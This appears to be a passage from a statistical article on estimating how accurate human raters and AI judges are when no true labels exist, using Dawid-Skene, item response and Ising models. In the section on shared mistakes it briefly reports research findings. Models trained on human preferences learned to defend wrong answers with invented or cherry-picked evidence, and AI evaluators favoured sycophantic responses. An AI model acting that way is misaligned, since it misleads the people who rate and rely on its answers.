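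Because EM can stop at a local maximum, the starting values matter. Vote shares are a sensible start, and running the algorithm from several random starts as well shows whether it reaches a better solution. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, propose a more elaborate start with mathematical guarantees, but it requires dividing by 2π − 1. This is zero when A is right half the time, so their method fails on randomly named pairs. Their suggestion to keep estimated accuracies slightly away from 0 and 1 during fitting is still useful, because EM can't move an estimate once it reaches either value.

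### Whether to include the AI labeler

An analyst can include the AI labeler in the model alongside the human raters, or estimate the true labels from the human raters alone and score the AI against them. Including the AI makes a study possible with only two human raters per pair. If the AI has labeled every pair, it also overlaps with every human rater, which helps when the human raters rarely label the same pairs.

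If the AI labeler is in the model, its accuracy should come from its estimated confusion matrix, not from how often it matches the model's final labels. Suppose three raters are each 80% accurate, the AI labeler is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. The model's final label matches the AI labeler's unless all three raters disagree with it. The AI labeler would match these labels on 94% of pairs, partly because it helped to determine them.

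Scoring it against labels estimated from the three raters alone has the opposite problem. Those labels would be right 89.6% of the time, and the AI labeler would match only 81.7% of them, as in the previous section's example. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects this, with the accuracy of the estimated labels in place of a single rater's:

*q* = (0.817 − 0.104) / (2 × 0.896 − 1) = 90%

The human-only approach needs more raters, but it prevents the AI labeler from influencing the labels it is scored against. This matters most when a study includes several similar AI models, since the full model could treat their shared errors as correct. Where there are enough raters, it makes sense to use both approaches. If the two estimates of *q* differ by more than sampling error, at least one of the model's assumptions is probably wrong.

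### Error bounds

If the true labels were known, 1,000 pairs would give a margin of error of 1.8 points for a 91% accurate labeler. With only two raters and the AI labeler, the margin was 3 points. Adding good raters narrows this gap by making the true labels more certain. Gao and Zhou prove that, as the numbers of raters and items both grow, the estimated accuracies become as precise as if the true labels were known.

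Their guarantee for a finite sample is much looser. With high probability, every estimated accuracy is within 2√(ln *m* / *m*) of the real one, where *m* is the number of items. That is 17 percentage points for 1,000 items and 6 for 10,000. The guarantee requires many raters per item and label frequencies that are not close to half, so a typical preference study wouldn't qualify.

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) gives a worst-case limit on how precisely any method can estimate workers' reliability. The limit depends on the average reliability of all the workers and on the reliability of the three most informative ones, and a method based on trios of workers reaches it. For a small study, finding three good labelers may therefore help more than hiring many weak ones.

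Other bounds limit the error in the estimated labels. Li and colleagues show that if *M* workers label every item with an average accuracy of *w*, a majority vote is wrong at most e^(−2*M*(*w* − ½)²) of the time. For three raters who are 80% accurate, the bound is 58%, while the actual error rate is 10.4%. The bound is informative only for larger groups. For 50 such raters, it is about 0.01%.

The Dawid-Skene model clearly outperforms a majority vote when a few raters are experts and the rest guess. If five of 100 raters are always right and the others toss coins, a majority vote is right only about 70% of the time. With enough items, the model can identify the five experts and rely on their labels. Gao and Zhou also describe a case where the majority vote does better. Half the raters are 80% accurate on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, while the other half do the reverse.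 Because the first group is more accurate on the common items, the model also gives its labels more weight on the rare items, where that group is guessing. A dataset with thousands of writing prompts and a few dozen about programming could cause the same problem.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers now often combine the judgments of several AI models, and two studies from 2026 compare the Dawid-Skene model with other ways of doing this. *AGORA* (Ahn, December 2026) presents a method that weights each judge by its reliability, estimated without human labels. The method uses a model from educational testing that takes into account the order of scores, so that 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the standard methods tested. Ahn also proves that the Dawid-Skene model needs several times as many items to reach the same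 accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold.

That proof is about rating scales. On a five-point scale, a Dawid-Skene confusion matrix has 20 free parameters per judge, while AGORA has five. With two possible labels, both have two per judge, so most of AGORA's advantage should disappear. Ahn reports that a version of AGORA for pairwise comparisons matched or outperformed the existing methods, which is a weaker result than the one for scores.

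*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested panels of 38 to 174 AI judges and reward models on four sets of response pairs with known correct answers. The main method estimated a single accuracy for each judge from half of the pairs, used those accuracies to weight the judges' votes, and calibrated the resulting probabilities, adjusting them to match how often the panel was right. Dawid-Skene EM performed similarly after the same calibration. The choice between the two methods seems to have mattered less than having correct answers to calibrate with.

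Li also compared keeping every judge with keeping only the five most accurate. The table gives the average log loss on the other half of the pairs. Lower is better, and a confident wrong answer raises the loss the most.

| Benchmark | Judges | All judges | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
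| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Weak judges helped because their disagreement showed which pairs the panel should be less confident about. A judge that is right only 30% of the time can be as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, since its votes can be reversed. But without calibration, dropping weak judges sometimes gave better results. A developer without known correct answers therefore can't assume that adding more AI judges to a Dawid-Skene model will improve it.

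## Item response models: allowing for hard pairs and severe raters

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a rater is equally likely to make a mistake on every pair with the same true label. But OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other much more often on easy summary pairs than on hard ones. In item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, each answer depends on both the person and the question. A strong student is more likely than a weak one to solve any given problem, and both do better on easy problems. For preference labels, the rater corresponds to the student and the pair to the problem.

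### Quality gaps, sensitivity and position

A simple IRT model for preferences is

P(rater picks the first response) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*k*(θ₁ − θ₂) + *b*))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the qualities of the two responses, *k* is the rater's sensitivity to quality, and *b* is the rater's lean toward whichever response comes first. A rater with *k* = 0 ignores quality. The true label is the response with the higher quality. If the first response is better by 1 and *b* = 0, a rater with *k* = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a rater with *k* = 2 picks it 88% of the time.

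With *k* = 1 and *b* = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models, with qualities in place of rewards. The extra terms let raters differ. For the same gap of 1, a rater with a sensitivity of 1 and a lean of 0.5 is right 82% of the time when the better response comes first and 62% when it comes second. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds an affinity term for the extra credit an AI judge gives to responses from a particular model, such as itself.

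### How hard pairs inflate estimated accuracy

In this example, three pairs have quality gaps of 2, 1 and 0.2. Every human rater has a sensitivity of 1, and the AI labeler has a sensitivity of 2. Neither the human raters nor the AI has a position lean, and their errors on any one pair are independent.

| Quality gap | Rater's accuracy | AI labeler's accuracy | Two raters agree | AI labeler and rater agree |
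|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 79.0% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 60.7% | 67.6% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| Average | 72% | 82% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

A study of many such pairs would find *a* = 63.4% and *c* = 68.4%. The two-equation correction, which assumes constant accuracy, converts these to accuracies of 76% for the raters and 86% for the AI labeler, both nearly four points too high.

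The reason is that errors cluster on the hard pairs. A rater is wrong 28% of the time overall. But if one rater is wrong, the pair is probably hard, so a second rater's chance of error rises to 35%, and the AI labeler's rises from 18% to 26%. These shared errors produce extra agreement, which the correction counts as accuracy. The three-labeler formula from the previous section gives the same inflated figures.

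The bias can be large. If two raters agree on 63.4% of pairs and are never worse than chance, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 63.4% to 75.9%, by the same algebra as for the agreement ceiling. The correction always returns the top of this range, which is right only if every pair is equally hard.

An AI labeler benefits from this only if it has trouble with the same pairs as the raters. If it were 82% accurate on all three pairs, the correction would underestimate its accuracy at 77%, because the estimate of the raters' accuracy would still be too high and there would be no shared errors to offset this.

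Varying difficulty also weakens the rule that an AI labeler is more accurate than a typical rater when *c* is higher than *a*. The rule works in the table because the AI labeler is better on every pair. An AI labeler that was 95%, 75% and 40% accurate on the three pairs would average 70%, below the raters' 72%. Yet it would agree with a rater 64.9% of the time, more often than another rater would. Agreement depends mostly on the easy pairs, since raters' labels on the hardest ones are close to random.

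### Estimating difficulty from the labels

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed a model called GLAD that estimates difficulty without any known answers. They designed it for people sorting images into two categories. In GLAD, the probability that a labeler gets an image right is

1 / (1 + e^−αβ)

where α is the labeler's ability and β is how easy the image is. When β is close to zero, everyone guesses. A labeler with negative ability is wrong more often than right, and the model can reverse that labeler's votes.

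Without a position lean, the preference model above has the same formula as GLAD. Sensitivity corresponds to α, the size of the quality gap to β, and the direction of the gap to the true label. But GLAD estimates each item's difficulty separately, while a model that estimates a quality for each response can link pairs that have a response in common. If summary A is much better than B, and B is slightly better than C, then A must be much better than C, even if nobody has compared A and C.

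Whitehill and colleagues fitted GLAD with the EM algorithm and compared it with other methods in a simulation. Fifty labelers sorted 1,000 images, half of them easy. All labelers got the easy images right. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and weak ones 54%. There were about 25 weak labelers for each good one. (The paper gives the opposite ratio, but with that ratio a majority vote would make almost no mistakes.) The error rate was 11.2% for a majority vote, 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 4.5% for GLAD.

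GLAD did better because Dawid-Skene gives good labelers too little weight on the hard images, where labelers disagree. Averaged over all images, good labelers are 97.5% accurate and weak ones 77%. If Dawid-Skene estimates those averages correctly, it counts a good labeler's vote as much as three weak labelers' votes. On the hard images, that vote should count as much as 18 of theirs.

The simulation favored GLAD because the images had only two levels of difficulty and 50 labels each. GLAD also did well on real data, where 20 online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed genuine enjoyment. Its labels matched those of two certified experts on 125 photographs, compared with 115 for a majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues didn't report Dawid-Skene's result for this task, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from modeling difficulty and how much from modeling ability.

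Preference datasets usually have far fewer labels per item, and even three per pair aren't enough to show whether difficulty varies. In the three-pair example, three raters would produce the same shares of 3–0 and 2–1 splits as raters who were 76% accurate on every pair. With four raters, 3–1 splits would make up 43.6% of pairs in the example, compared with 46.4% if accuracy were constant. It would take about 1,300 pairs with four labels each for that difference to reach two standard errors.

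To calculate average accuracy when difficulty varies, the analyst has to assume how the gaps are distributed. Whitehill and colleagues, for example, assumed that the logarithm of β follows a bell curve. When each pair has only a few labels, this assumption can noticeably affect the estimate.

### Close pairs matter less for rankings

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that mistakes on close pairs do little harm when the goal is to rank responses. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a label changes the log-likelihood by the size of the quality gap. A reversed label on the first pair in the example is therefore ten times as strong a sign of error as one on the third, but an agreement rate counts both equally.

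Six small AI judges compared pairs of texts from two sets, 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times on 96% of the pairs with the widest gaps and 66% of those with the narrowest. Gemma-3-4B did so on only 22% of all pairs, and always chose the first text shown on the rest. Yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, close to the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs.

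Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the widest gaps correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90). On the narrowest gaps, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. A low *q* caused mainly by close pairs is therefore less worrying for someone ranking texts than for someone who needs each label to be right. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as AI judges improve and people use them to separate models of nearly equal quality.

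### Severe raters and the many-facet Rasch model

Many evaluations ask people to score each response instead of choosing between two. Two raters may then rank responses identically while one gives consistently lower scores. The many-facet Rasch model is an IRT model that separates this severity from quality. (A facet is anything that influences the score, such as the response, the rater or the criterion.) Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version:

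log(probability of a score / probability of the score one point lower) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the response |
| δ | Strictness of the criterion (high scores may be harder to get for coverage than for coherence) |
| ρ | Severity of the rater |
| τ | Difficulty of moving up to this particular score, estimated separately for each rater |

Suppose a summary has a quality of 2, the criterion has a strictness of 0.5, and τ is zero for the step from 6 to 7. If a severe rater (ρ = 0.5) gives the summary either a 6 or a 7, the probability that it is a 7 is 73%. For a lenient rater (ρ = −0.5), the probability is 88%. The τ terms describe how a rater uses the scale. If the terms are far apart, the rater gives middle scores to responses of very different quality.

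The model can separate severity from quality only if raters score some of the same summaries. If one rater scored a batch that nobody else saw, low scores could reflect a harsh rater or bad summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to scores that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries from 19 sources, which included language models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. The raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. On the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values to the many 7s, which raise the agreement expected by chance. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time.

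Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, who also used mostly the middle of the scale, had scored summaries from one of OpenAI's larger models trained with human feedback. In the raw averages, that model ranked third among the language models, behind two trained on news summaries. After the adjustment, it and a smaller model trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

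The evidence for this striking change is weak. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source because a single model covering all 19 could not be estimated. Separate fits can give the same rater different levels of severity, and the estimates did vary from source to source. Scores from such fits are comparable only if their scales are linked. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A severe rater would then lower every source's scores alike, so correcting for severity should change the ranking very little. The overlap must have been less complete than that, however, since 639 articles with 19 summaries each would have needed more than 12,000 ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept.

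The adjustment also doesn't carry over to preference labels. A severe rater marks both responses down, so ρ cancels when the rater chooses between them. Severity can still distort preferences derived from scores if different raters scored the two responses. When one rater compares the responses directly, the rater's sensitivity and position lean matter instead.

### AI judges as raters

AI judges also differ in severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed AI judges of hate speech on a scale built from human ratings. It kept the human estimates for the texts and questions fixed and estimated only how severe each AI judge was and how it used the scale. All the AI judges were less severe than the median human rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries. Separate models allow the two groups to have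 different ideas of quality but make their severities harder to compare.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, asked whether AI judges are stable enough to be worth comparing with people at all. They gave seven AI judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model, an IRT model for ordered scores:

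P(score of at least *s*) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

As before, θ is the quality of the response. Each version of the prompt has its own sensitivity α and its own threshold β for each score.

A judge had to pass two tests. First, the spread of quality among responses with the same score had to stay similar across the four prompts, with a standard deviation of at most 10% of the mean. Second, at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to reflect differences between responses rather than estimation error. On the SummEval news summaries, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed both tests. GPT-4o passed on relevance, consistency and fluency but failed on coherence because its scores depended too much on the wording of the prompt. No judge passed on every criterion across the datasets.

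More detailed instructions generally made judges of dialogue less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale improved the second measure, but moving to 7 points brought little consistent further gain.

A judge can pass both tests and still be wrong, because its biases can affect its scores under all four prompts. Choi, Park and colleagues therefore compared the judges' estimates with people's in a second stage. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimated quality rose steadily with the human score, although on a different scale. For some image-editing tasks, the judges' estimates leveled off or fell as the human score rose, which suggests that the judges were assessing something different from what people assessed. The method applies only to scores, and it doesn't model position bias or a preference for long responses.

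### Rankings that weight AI judges

Several recent models of pairwise choices give each AI judge its own sensitivity. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the preference formula above without the position lean, and assigns a quality to each language model instead of each response. In one panel of eight judges, estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. If two language models differed in quality by half a point, the most sensitive judge would prefer the better one 85% of the time, and the least sensitive would choose almost at random.

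Ignoring such differences can make a ranking look more certain than it is. In simulations, 95% confidence intervals from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model contained the true quality less than 95% of the time. The problem got worse with more data because the intervals shrank while the bias remained.

On data from Chatbot Arena, weighting ten AI judges by sensitivity raised the correlation between their ranking of models and the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. The weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu, Tan and colleagues present as a correction. But the top three models scored 0.73, 0.73 and 0.70, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so their order could easily be due to chance.

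In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a similar model that also uses each judge's confidence. They combined eight judges on SummEval and compared the resulting rankings with human scores.

| Method | Average rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Average the judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Bradley-Terry with equal judges | 0.494 |
| Bradley-Terry with a sensitivity for each judge | 0.505 |

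Most of the improvement came from the Bradley-Terry model itself, and estimating a separate sensitivity for each judge added only about 0.01. The estimated sensitivities correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge matched the human scores, and more strongly, at 0.90, with how rarely it gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A). A judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing can therefore still get a high weight.

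### Biases that all the labelers share

These models choose the quality scale that best explains the labels. Suppose a short, accurate summary has a true quality of 1 and a longer one with an error has a quality of 0.5, but every rater, human or AI, gives the longer one an extra point for length. The longer summary then appears better by half a point. A rater with a sensitivity of 1 picks the accurate summary 38% of the time, and an AI labeler with a sensitivity of 2 picks it only 27% of the time. An IRT model fitted to many such pairs would assign higher quality to the longer summaries and estimate that the AI labeler is more accurate than the other rater.

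Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without known answers, their method can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. Xu, Tan and colleagues warn that sensitivity measures how strongly a judge follows the estimated ranking, not whether the judge is right. Their model also assumes that judges' errors are independent given quality and sensitivity.

Adding a term for length to the model isn't enough to correct for a judge's preference for long responses. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone can't separate quality from a fixed bonus for a feature such as length. For example, a long summary has an apparent quality of 1.5 whether its quality is 1 and the bonus is 0.5, or its quality is 0.5 and the bonus is 1, so the model predicts the same choices either way. In 48 sets of comparisons by real AI judges,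 changing the assumed bonus didn't affect the model's fit, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position lean can be separated from quality, because a judge can see the same two responses in both orders.

Software will still estimate the length bonus, but the estimate depends on the prior. The usual prior assumes that length and quality are unrelated. Correcting for length under this assumption improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes attractive but worse answers, but worsened them on SummEval. Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest checking the correction against a few trusted labels, or showing judges the same content at two lengths. The second approach makes the bonus identifiable, as long as the extra words don't change the quality.

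We can also use human labels to measure how an AI judge's biases differ from people's. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the AI judge's score as a rescaled human preference plus adjustments for features such as length. The method can detect that an AI judge favors long responses more than people do, and correct for the difference. But like other methods that treat human labels as the truth, it does not remove any bias toward length that people have themselves.

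## When the AI and the raters make the same mistakes

An AI labeler and a rater who are both biased toward long summaries will sometimes agree on the wrong one. The formula that assumes independent errors counts that agreement in the AI labeler's favor, so it overestimates the AI labeler's accuracy. The size of the overestimate depends on how often the two are wrong together.

### The range of possible accuracies

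Suppose raters are right on 85% of pairs (*p*) and the AI labeler matches a rater on 80% (*c*). Let *u* be the share of pairs on which both are wrong. Both are then right on *c* − *u* of all pairs. The rater is wrong on 1 − *p*, and the AI labeler is right on all of those except *u*. Adding the two cases in which the AI labeler is right gives

*q* = *c* + (1 − *p*) − 2*u*

With these figures, *q* is 95% minus twice *u*. The rater is wrong on 15% of pairs, so *u* is between 0 and 15%, and the AI labeler's accuracy can be anywhere from 65% to 95%. In general, if *p* and *c* add up to more than 1, *q* is between *p* + *c* − 1 and 1 − |*p* − *c*|.

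| Share of the rater's mistakes that the AI labeler repeats | Both wrong | AI labeler's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% |
| 7% (independent errors) | 1.1% | 93% |
| 20% | 3% | 89% |
| 33% | 5% | 85% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 80% |
| All | 15% | 65% |

If we assume the AI's mistakes are independent of the raters', we estimate its accuracy at 93%, which is close to the top of the possible range. Its true accuracy could be at most 2 points higher but as much as 28 points lower. If the AI repeats more than a third of the raters' mistakes, it is less accurate than they are.

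The table assumes *p* is known. If *p* is instead estimated from how often two raters agree, mistakes that the raters share with each other push the estimate of *q* the other way. In the next table, two raters and an AI labeler are each 80% accurate. Any two of them are both wrong on 4% of pairs if their errors are independent, and on 10% if they share mistakes.

| Who shares mistakes | *a* | *c* | Estimated *p* | Estimated *q* |
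|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 68% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| The raters with each other | 80% | 68% | 89% | 73% |
| The AI labeler with each rater | 68% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| All three | 80% | 80% | 89% | 89% |

### Where shared mistakes come from

Response length is a well-documented cause of mistakes shared by AI and human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which people tended to choose the longer response, and reward models trained on such choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. AI judges also favor long responses, though their bias differs from people's.

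Training on human preferences can also reward text that is merely convincing. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which models trained this way learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Human approval rose, while correctness barely changed. A model that has learned to write such answers may well also favor them when judging other answers.

But people and AI models don't share every bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared their choices between ordinary responses and versions with an added flaw. Reward models' preference for structured responses was fairly close to people's, but AI evaluators chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the responses people preferred were only slightly more agreeable than the ones they rejected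 in Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH data, and often less agreeable in Community Alignment. A bias that only the AI labeler has distorts the estimate less than a shared one, because it makes the AI labeler disagree with raters more often, which lowers *c*.

AI models can also resemble one another because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture.

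### How often AI judges are wrong together

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation between AI judges' errors on preference pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The correlation is 0 if two judges' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. It averaged 0.21 among ten judges, which were five small open-weight models with two prompts each. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although each was right on 91–93% of pairs. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

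Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and three judges are each 97% accurate, with independent errors. Each would appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the average correlation. But they report this for the ten open-weight judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels would have little effect on the correlation.

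*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a steadier reference, the majority answer of 100 people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72%, compared with the 94% that independent votes would have given. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of that gap. In about half of the errors on those 51 items, a model saw a contradiction where most people didn't.

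Mistakes that people and models share are harder to measure, because measuring them requires trusted labels that came from neither. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives a small example. People and language models could work out when a bowl of soup gets warmer, but both did badly when the soup was on the table and the answer was "colder".

In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, most models did worse on the puzzles that people missed. Aya Expanse 32B solved 47% of the puzzles where all three human judgments were right, and 18% of those where all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles where all three were wrong, so a strong model doesn't have to fail where people do. Word puzzles have definite answers, though, and a model has less opportunity to learn human mistakes from them than from human preferences.

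### What another AI judge adds

Suppose a rater's label has an 80% chance of being right, and three AI judges, each 80% accurate, all support it. If everyone's errors are independent, the label is 99.6% likely to be right. If the three judges always give the same answer, they count as one judge, and the probability is 94%. If they also repeat the rater's mistakes, the probability is still 80%. An analyst who assumes independence will report 99.6% in all three cases.

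A formula from survey sampling gives a rough measure of this loss. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is only as precise as it would be with

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were worth about 3.5 by this measure, and Kohli's nine were worth about 2.2. As *n* grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so nine hundred judges like Kohli's would be worth only about 2.6. The formula doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, but unanimous votes were also weaker evidence than they seemed. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Independent votes would have made it right 99.99% of the time.

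Adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of this mixed panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

Checking a single label repeatedly can also fail. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider a rater who prefers the longer of two responses and reviewers who approve the label because they like length too. They prove that repeated approvals can make a wrong label seem almost certain if the analyst assumes the checks are independent. Their method tracks two possibilities, that the label is right and that the reviewers share a bias, and uses them to decide when to pay for a new label or an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this lowered the expected cost of checking and errors by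 an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked the two possibilities separately. To use the method, the analyst must know in advance how strongly a bias would affect each kind of check.

### How shared errors mislead the Dawid-Skene model

A latent-truth model looks for categories that explain why labelers agree. If labelers share mistakes, it will treat some of those mistakes as the truth. Data from Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show how large the effect can be. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each judged whether 1,000 responses were toxic, and experts supplied trusted labels. Fitting the Dawid-Skene model to the published shares of the eight possible answer patterns, without the experts' labels, gives these accuracies:

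| Model | Accuracy against the experts | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73% | 89% |
| Claude-2 | 53% | 66% |

The model also estimates that 51% of the responses are toxic, while the experts labeled 65% toxic. Yet it reproduces the share of every answer pattern exactly, so an analyst could not detect the error from the fit. The experts' labels show that the error arises because the AI models often make the same mistakes. All three wrongly flagged 15 of the 350 harmless responses, while independent errors would have produced about one such case. All three also missed the same 14% of the toxic responses, about three times as many as independent errors would have produced.

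Statisticians have found the same pattern outside AI. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a survey that asked 954 university graduates about bad grades in three ways. University records showed that 26% of those who had received a D or an F denied it when asked directly. The latent-truth model estimated 2%, presumably because graduates who left out a bad grade in one answer often did so in another. In a study of three hearing tests, the model estimated that the first test wrongly flagged 13% of people with normal hearing, but the true figure was 40%.

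Spencer explains why such models tend to underestimate error rates. If the labelers do better than guessing and the model's categories fully explain their agreement, the estimated error rates can't be higher than the true ones.

### Models that allow for shared mistakes

An Ising model, which physicists first used to study magnets, adds a term for each pair of judges. If *v* is 1 when a judge votes for category 1 and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

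exp(Σ *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ)

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. The value of *h*ⱼ depends on the true label and sets how much judge *j* leans toward category 1. A positive *W*ⱼₖ makes judges *j* and *k* more likely to vote for category 1 together.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges. Judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, and judge 2 tends to differ from them. Suppose judge 1 votes 0 and the other two vote 1. A calculation that uses each judge's correct error rates but assumes independence puts the probability that the true label is 1 at 97%. The Ising model, which accounts for dependence between judges, puts it at 4%, because judge 3 almost never sides with judge 2 against judge 1 when the true label is 1. This combination of votes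 is rare, though, and over all possible votes in the example, assuming independence raises the error rate only from about 14% to 16%.

Their separation result shows that the extra error from assuming independence doesn't always shrink as the number of judges grows. In the case they construct, judges are only loosely connected when the true label is 0, but vote as a bloc when it is 1. Suppose half of all items are 1s, and the bloc votes 0 on a quarter of them. A rule that assumes independence will treat each lopsided vote for 0 as overwhelming evidence that the label is 0, so it will be wrong on 12.5% of all items however many judges there are. The best rule treats a very lopsided vote in either direction as evidence for 1, and its error rate falls toward zero as judges are added.

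That advantage depends on judges being more closely connected when one label is true than when the other is. If the analyst randomly chooses which response to call A and which to call B, the connections are the same whichever response is better, so the best rule in an Ising model is again a weighted vote. The advantage could return if the analyst always called the longer response A.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested six AI judges on three tasks. The table compares the accuracy of the combined labels.

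| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model with label-dependent connections |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 72% | 79% |
| Is a news summary correct? | 61% | 68% |

In all three tasks, the two labels have different meanings, so the gains may be smaller for randomly named pairs.

Repeated judgments from one model require a different approach because they are far from independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked each of seven models ten times whether an answer was correct. On the benchmark's balanced set, ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If a statistical model assumes independence, it counts this consistency as evidence of accuracy. Such a model underestimated the total error rate (false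 acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, by a median of 0.31.

Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each item its own probability of a positive answer, drawn from a beta distribution. A single added parameter sets how strongly repeated answers to the same item are correlated. The model generally needs at least five answers per item. It underestimated the total error rate in 26 of the 42 cases, and its median error was 0.13. But it helped little when the correlation was very high, because an AI that gives the same wrong answer every time looks much like one that is always right. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.90 and ten answers per item, the beta-binomial model underestimated a true error rate of 0.25 by 0.19.

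### Different explanations for the same labels

Suppose three labelers agree unanimously on 73% of pairs, and each of them is the lone dissenter on 9%. Here are two possible explanations:

| | Independent errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which a shared bias makes all three wrong | 0% | 10% |
| Accuracy on the remaining pairs | 90% | 89% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Unanimous pairs | 73% | 73% |
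| Pairs on which a given labeler is the lone dissenter | 9% | 9% |

If the analyst named the responses at random, the two explanations predict exactly the same labels, so no amount of data from these three labelers can show which is right.

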